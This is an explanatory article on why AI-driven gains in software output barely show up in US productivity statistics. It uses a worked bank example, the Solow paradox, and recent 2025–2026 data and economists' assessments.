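Suppose a bank's software team costs $10 million a year and starts producing twice as much software with AI agents. The accounts still show $10 million of new software because the team's cost hasn't changed. If wages rise by 4% the next year, the recorded value rises to $10.4 million, but a price index that follows wages also rises by 4%, so real output stays at $10 million. Hours haven't changed either, so measured productivity is flat even though the team produces twice as much software.

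If the bank instead halves the team and still gets the same software, recorded investment falls to $5 million. Recorded output and hours both fall by half, so measured productivity again stays the same. If it keeps the whole team and spends another $1 million on AI tools, the recorded value of its software probably rises by about $1 million, whether or not the tools help.

As of 2023, the price index for software in the US accounts rested largely on the prices of prepackaged software and the wages of programmers and systems analysts, with an adjustment for changes in productivity. The adjustment adds some growth to the measured output of in-house teams, but it is not based on a count of what each team produced. If AI suddenly doubled a team's output, most of the gain would not appear in the accounts unless the adjustment changed just as suddenly.

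Using prepackaged software prices can even push the figures the wrong way. Suppose the index gives equal weight to wages, which rise by 4%, and prepackaged software prices, which rise by 7.2% as in 2024, so the index rises by 5.6%. Before any productivity adjustment, the bank team's $10.4 million becomes about $9.8 million of real output, 1.5% less than the year before, because other companies charged more for their programs.

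The gains from better in-house software can still appear elsewhere in the statistics. If the new payment system lets the bank handle more customers with the same staff, the bank's output per hour may rise. That rise would come later and count as banking productivity, with nothing to link it to the programmers.

Software investment figures have the same weakness. Maharaj and colleagues report that publishing companies more than doubled their investment in prepackaged and own-account software in 2022, and suggest that software investment may be a sign of growing AI use. ChatGPT came out only that November, so most of the jump must have had other causes. Hiring probably explains some of it, since adding programmers directly raises the recorded value of own-account software.

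### The Solow paradox

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for years, yet US productivity growth was slow. Economists called this puzzle the *Solow paradox*.

The gains arrived about eight years later. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) describe a surge in US output per hour from 1995 to 2004, which they attribute mainly to the country's role in the global information technology industry. In the 2010s, labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, roughly half the boom-year rate, according to Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026).

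Much of the measured productivity gain came from making computers rather than using them. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026), companies that make computers and electronics account for over a quarter of all growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) from 1997 to 2024, although they produce only about 1.5% of the economy's value added. The makers of AI models could likewise raise national productivity figures before most of their customers become more productive.

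### AI in recent national growth

US output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is a gain of about 0.9% in the quarter itself. Output per hour rose 2.1% from a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so growth in the previous three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

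Longer averages show faster productivity growth. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* puts the trend at 2.5% a year, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. Part of the increase may come from an error in measured hours. BLS corrects its job counts using state unemployment insurance records, which leave out unauthorised immigrants. If those people are still working, the corrected hours are too low and productivity looks too high.

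The optimistic view is that a boom like the computer boom of the 1990s has started. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that companies were moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Fortune (2026) reports that labour productivity has been growing well while total factor productivity lags, and that the same gap opened around 1996, early in the computer boom.

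Sceptics also point to that gap. Unlike total factor productivity, labour productivity can rise just because workers have more equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, and that its growth had slowed for two years in a row. Mihov calculates that this growth has turned negative in 2026. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for hours or for how intensively companies use their staff and equipment.

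Industry figures provide some support for the view that AI has raised productivity. Nine of the 11 industries that used AI most had faster growth in total factor productivity than the whole economy between 2021 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which does not claim that AI was the cause. But computer systems design and publishing, which includes software, had already contributed a large share of the economy's productivity gains since 1997, so their fast growth is not new. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, found that AI was associated with higher productivity, but the result weakened when they changed their assumptions about when AI became widespread.

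The Atlanta Fed surveyed about 750 executives and found that the productivity gains they perceived from AI were larger than researchers could measure from indicators such as revenue, according to Fortune. The researchers suggested that the extra output had yet to arrive. Alternatively, the executives may have overestimated the gains, as the developers in METR's first trial overestimated their own speed.

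Most economists at the Federal Reserve who have published on the question see little effect so far. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, though they expect large gains eventually. A July 2026 Federal Reserve note reports that financial markets react strongly to AI news, while output and employment data show limited signs of a broad change.

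Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, 2026). AI's clear effect so far has been on spending. Furman estimates that building data centres and the accompanying stock-market boom have raised GDP by about 0.6%. This extra demand can also raise measured productivity for a while if companies meet it by working their existing staff harder.

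In July, Furman put AI's total contribution to productivity since 2019 at perhaps half a percentage point, according to 冯. Output per hour had grown by an average of 2.1% a year over that time, or about 14% in total, so AI would account for roughly 1/28 of the growth. Even if all of AI's contribution came after the start of 2023, it would be less than 0.2 points a year, which is too small to identify in a national series whose growth can go from about 1.6% to 3.6% within a year. Furman estimates that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI, and expects national productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year as others catch up.
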